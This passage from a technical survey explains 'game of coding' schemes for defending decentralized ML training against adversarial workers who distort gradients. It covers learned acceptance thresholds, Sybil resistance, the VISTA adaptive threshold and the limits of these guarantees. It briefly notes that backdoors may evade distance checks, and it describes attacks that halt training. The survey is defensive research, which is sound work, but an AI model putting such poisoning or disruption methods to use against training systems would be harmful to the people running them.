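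That method does not account for what the server loses while it experiments. In *Learning from Acceptance*, Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali (2026) measure the loss in every round relative to always using the best fixed threshold. Their algorithm concentrates on promising thresholds and adds new ones only in regions it has not explored enough. They prove that the average loss per round tends to zero if small changes in the threshold or the acceptance rate have limited effects on the server's utility. In a simulation of 100,000 rounds, the earlier method spent 45,920 rounds exploring. The new one tried 11 thresholds and reduced the total loss by 37%.

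Both methods assume a myopic adversary, which maximises its utility in each round without considering later ones. An adversary that planned ahead could cause rejections under strict thresholds and behave well under loose ones. The server would learn that only loose thresholds work and settle on one, which the adversary could then exploit. The survey lists this as an open problem.

### Many accounts and one honest worker

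With more than two workers, the server accepts if the highest and lowest reports differ by at most ηΔ, and it uses their midpoint as its estimate. *Game of Coding: Sybil Resistant Decentralized Machine Learning with Minimal Trust Assumption* (2024) proves that extra accounts don't help the adversary, even if only one worker is honest.

Only the highest and lowest reports count, so nine accounts that all add 6.14 have the same effect as one. The adversary does worse by using the accounts to control both extremes. For example, if one account adds 3.4 and another subtracts 3.3, the midpoint is only 0.05 from the correct answer. The proof replaces all of the adversary's reports with the one furthest from the correct answer, then removes the duplicates. The equilibrium stays the same at each step.

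This result concerns the error and the chance of acceptance. The adversary's utility doesn't depend on how many of its accounts get paid, so a server that pays a flat reward per account would still pay nine times for one calculation.

Adding honest workers can help or hurt the server. For a distortion to pass, all the honest workers' reports must lie close to the adversary's, so with ten honest workers, a distortion of 6.14 would pass in only 12% of rounds instead of 81%. But the adversary would respond by choosing a different distortion. The survey describes one example where the server ends up better off and one where it ends up worse off.

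### From single numbers to gradients

*Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and colleagues, 2026) solves the game for lists of numbers of any length, such as gradients, with one honest worker and one adversary. The honest worker's report is equally likely to fall anywhere within a distance Δ of the correct list, and the server accepts if the two reports are at most ηΔ apart. As with single numbers, the server can find its best threshold by searching over only two quantities, the threshold and the acceptance probability. The game for lists with more than two workers remains unsolved.

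*Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2026) considers an adversary that adapts its distortion to the correct answer, for instance by attacking harder when the gradient is large. The paper shows that adapting gives the adversary no advantage. Acceptance and error depend only on how far the reports are from the correct answer, so the adversary would get the same probability of acceptance and mean squared error if it averaged its distortions over all possible answers and used the resulting mixture every time.

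The proof requires that the adversary can't see the honest worker's error. If it could read the honest report first, it could place its own exactly 6.75 away, on whichever side did more damage. In the worked example, the server would then accept every round, with an MSE of 15.1. When the adversary can't see the honest report, the server accepts 81% of rounds, with an MSE of 10.1. An open system therefore has to keep reports secret until all of them have been submitted.

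The value of Δ is a bigger obstacle in federated learning, where clients train on private data and Δ has to cover the differences between their honest updates. Δ can be small when workers repeat the same calculation, because honest answers then differ only through rounding, approximation or the choice of examples. If federated learning needs a Δ 100 times as large, the same η allows 100 times as much distortion. A hospital with unusual data might also cause rejections in every round. The method suits training on public text, as in Gauntlet, better than training on hospital records.

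Distance is also an imperfect measure of harm, because a backdoor may require only a small change to each update. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work combining cryptography and machine learning, notes that researchers have applied the approach to small models and that its effect on large models under deliberately chosen deviations still needs study.

### VISTA: changing the threshold during training

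A single threshold is a poor choice for a whole training run. Early on, the gradient is large, so the server can tolerate considerable distortion and still move the model in a useful direction. Near the end, the same distortion can be larger than the gradient.

Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, adjust the threshold accordingly. Their algorithm aims for

MSE = constant × (size of the gradient)²,

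within the range the available thresholds allow. As the gradient shrinks, η falls until it reaches 2. From then on, the server also reduces its step size each time it accepts a round. When it rejects a round, the model stays as it was. The server doesn't know the current gradient when it sets the threshold, so it uses a running average of the gradients it has accepted.

The main theorem shows that, over T rounds, the smallest expected squared gradient is at most a constant times ln T/√T. This bound shrinks about as fast as it does in standard training without an adversary. For a neural network, a gradient near zero means training has almost stopped making progress, but the model may still be poor.

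The constant can be large because it is inversely proportional to the lowest acceptance probability. If the server accepts 1% instead of 37% of rounds at η = 2, the limit is up to 37 times as high, and the server needs more than a thousand times as many rounds to make up for it.

The theorem also assumes that the server knows the exact size of each gradient and how the adversary will respond to each threshold. The most restrictive assumption is that accepted estimates are correct on average, so that distortions in different rounds tend to cancel. Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that a myopic adversary's equilibrium distortion is symmetric.

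But if the server averages the two reports, an adversary that always adds z gets the same PA and MSE in each round as one that randomly adds or subtracts it, so it has no reason to randomize. If the adversary in the worked example always pushes in the same direction, accepted estimates at η = 2 have an average error of about 1.4Δ. Training a model with one parameter would then settle where the true gradient is 1.4Δ, not zero. The convergence result, like the theorem of Dorner and colleagues on many rounds of training, therefore does not cover steady pushes in one direction, such as those from flipped labels.

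The experiments use the symmetric distortion. In two of them, one honest worker and one adversary trained a neural network for 5,000 rounds. One experiment used a small network on handwritten digits, and the other used a network with 11 million parameters on CIFAR-10. High fixed thresholds reduced the training loss quickly at first, while lower ones reduced it more later. VISTA did better overall than the fixed thresholds on both tasks. A simpler test with ten workers, up to nine of them adversarial, gave the same pattern.

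These results support adapting the threshold, but they compare it only with fixed thresholds, and the neural-network results cover training loss, not accuracy on new images. The adversary's weight on ln PA was 0.0003 for the digits and 0.00001 for CIFAR-10. The researchers chose these values to produce a meaningful trade-off between acceptance and error, so they aren't evidence of how much real workers care about being paid.

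### A guarantee for the server

The game of coding is never incentive-compatible for the adversary. A distortion of (η − 1)Δ always passes and causes a larger error than an honest report, so an adversary that gains from error will prefer it at every threshold.

The server gets a limit on the damage instead. If it accepts, its estimate lies within ηΔ/2 of the honest report, which lies within Δ of the correct answer. The estimate is therefore never off by more than

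(η/2 + 1)Δ.

At η = 6.75, the limit is about 4.4Δ. It holds whatever the adversary wants and however many accounts it has, as long as at least one worker is honest and Δ is correct. The predicted values of PA and MSE are less reliable because they also depend on the adversary's preferences.

Honest workers have no comparable guarantee. Each is paid only when the server accepts, which happens with probability 0.81 at η = 6.75 and 0.37 at η = 2. If a calculation costs 2, honest work is individually rational only if the reward is at least 2/0.81 ≈ 2.5 in the first case and 2/0.37 ≈ 5.4 in the second. The model omits this cost and assumes that honest workers stay honest. Workers who care only about money could all report a gradient of zero without calculating anything, an uninformative equilibrium like those in peer prediction.

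An adversary that cares more about damage than reward distorts more, and the server rejects more rounds. In another of the survey's examples, the adversary keeps some of its utility even if the server never accepts, and the server values getting an answer much less. The best threshold is then 2, and the server accepts nothing, so the adversary gives up its reward and the server gets no result.

The analysis assumes that utility always rises with PA, so it excludes an adversary that prefers rejection. Such an adversary can halt training completely by sending an absurd report every round, even if it controls only one worker in a hundred, because the server accepts only when all the reports are close together. If the server can count on an honest majority, robust aggregation, such as the median, protects it better against this attack.

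Withholding the reward deters such an adversary only if the reward is worth more to it than stopping the training. Requiring a deposit would raise the adversary's cost, but when two reports conflict, the server can't tell which worker should lose the deposit. To find out, the server could repeat the calculation itself in a random sample of rejected rounds. At η = 6.75, the adversary's report must be more than 5.75Δ from the correct answer to force a rejection, so even a recalculation with an error of Δ would identify the adversary. At η = 2, the adversary can force some rejections with a distortion barely larger than an honest error, so the same check could not reliably identify it.
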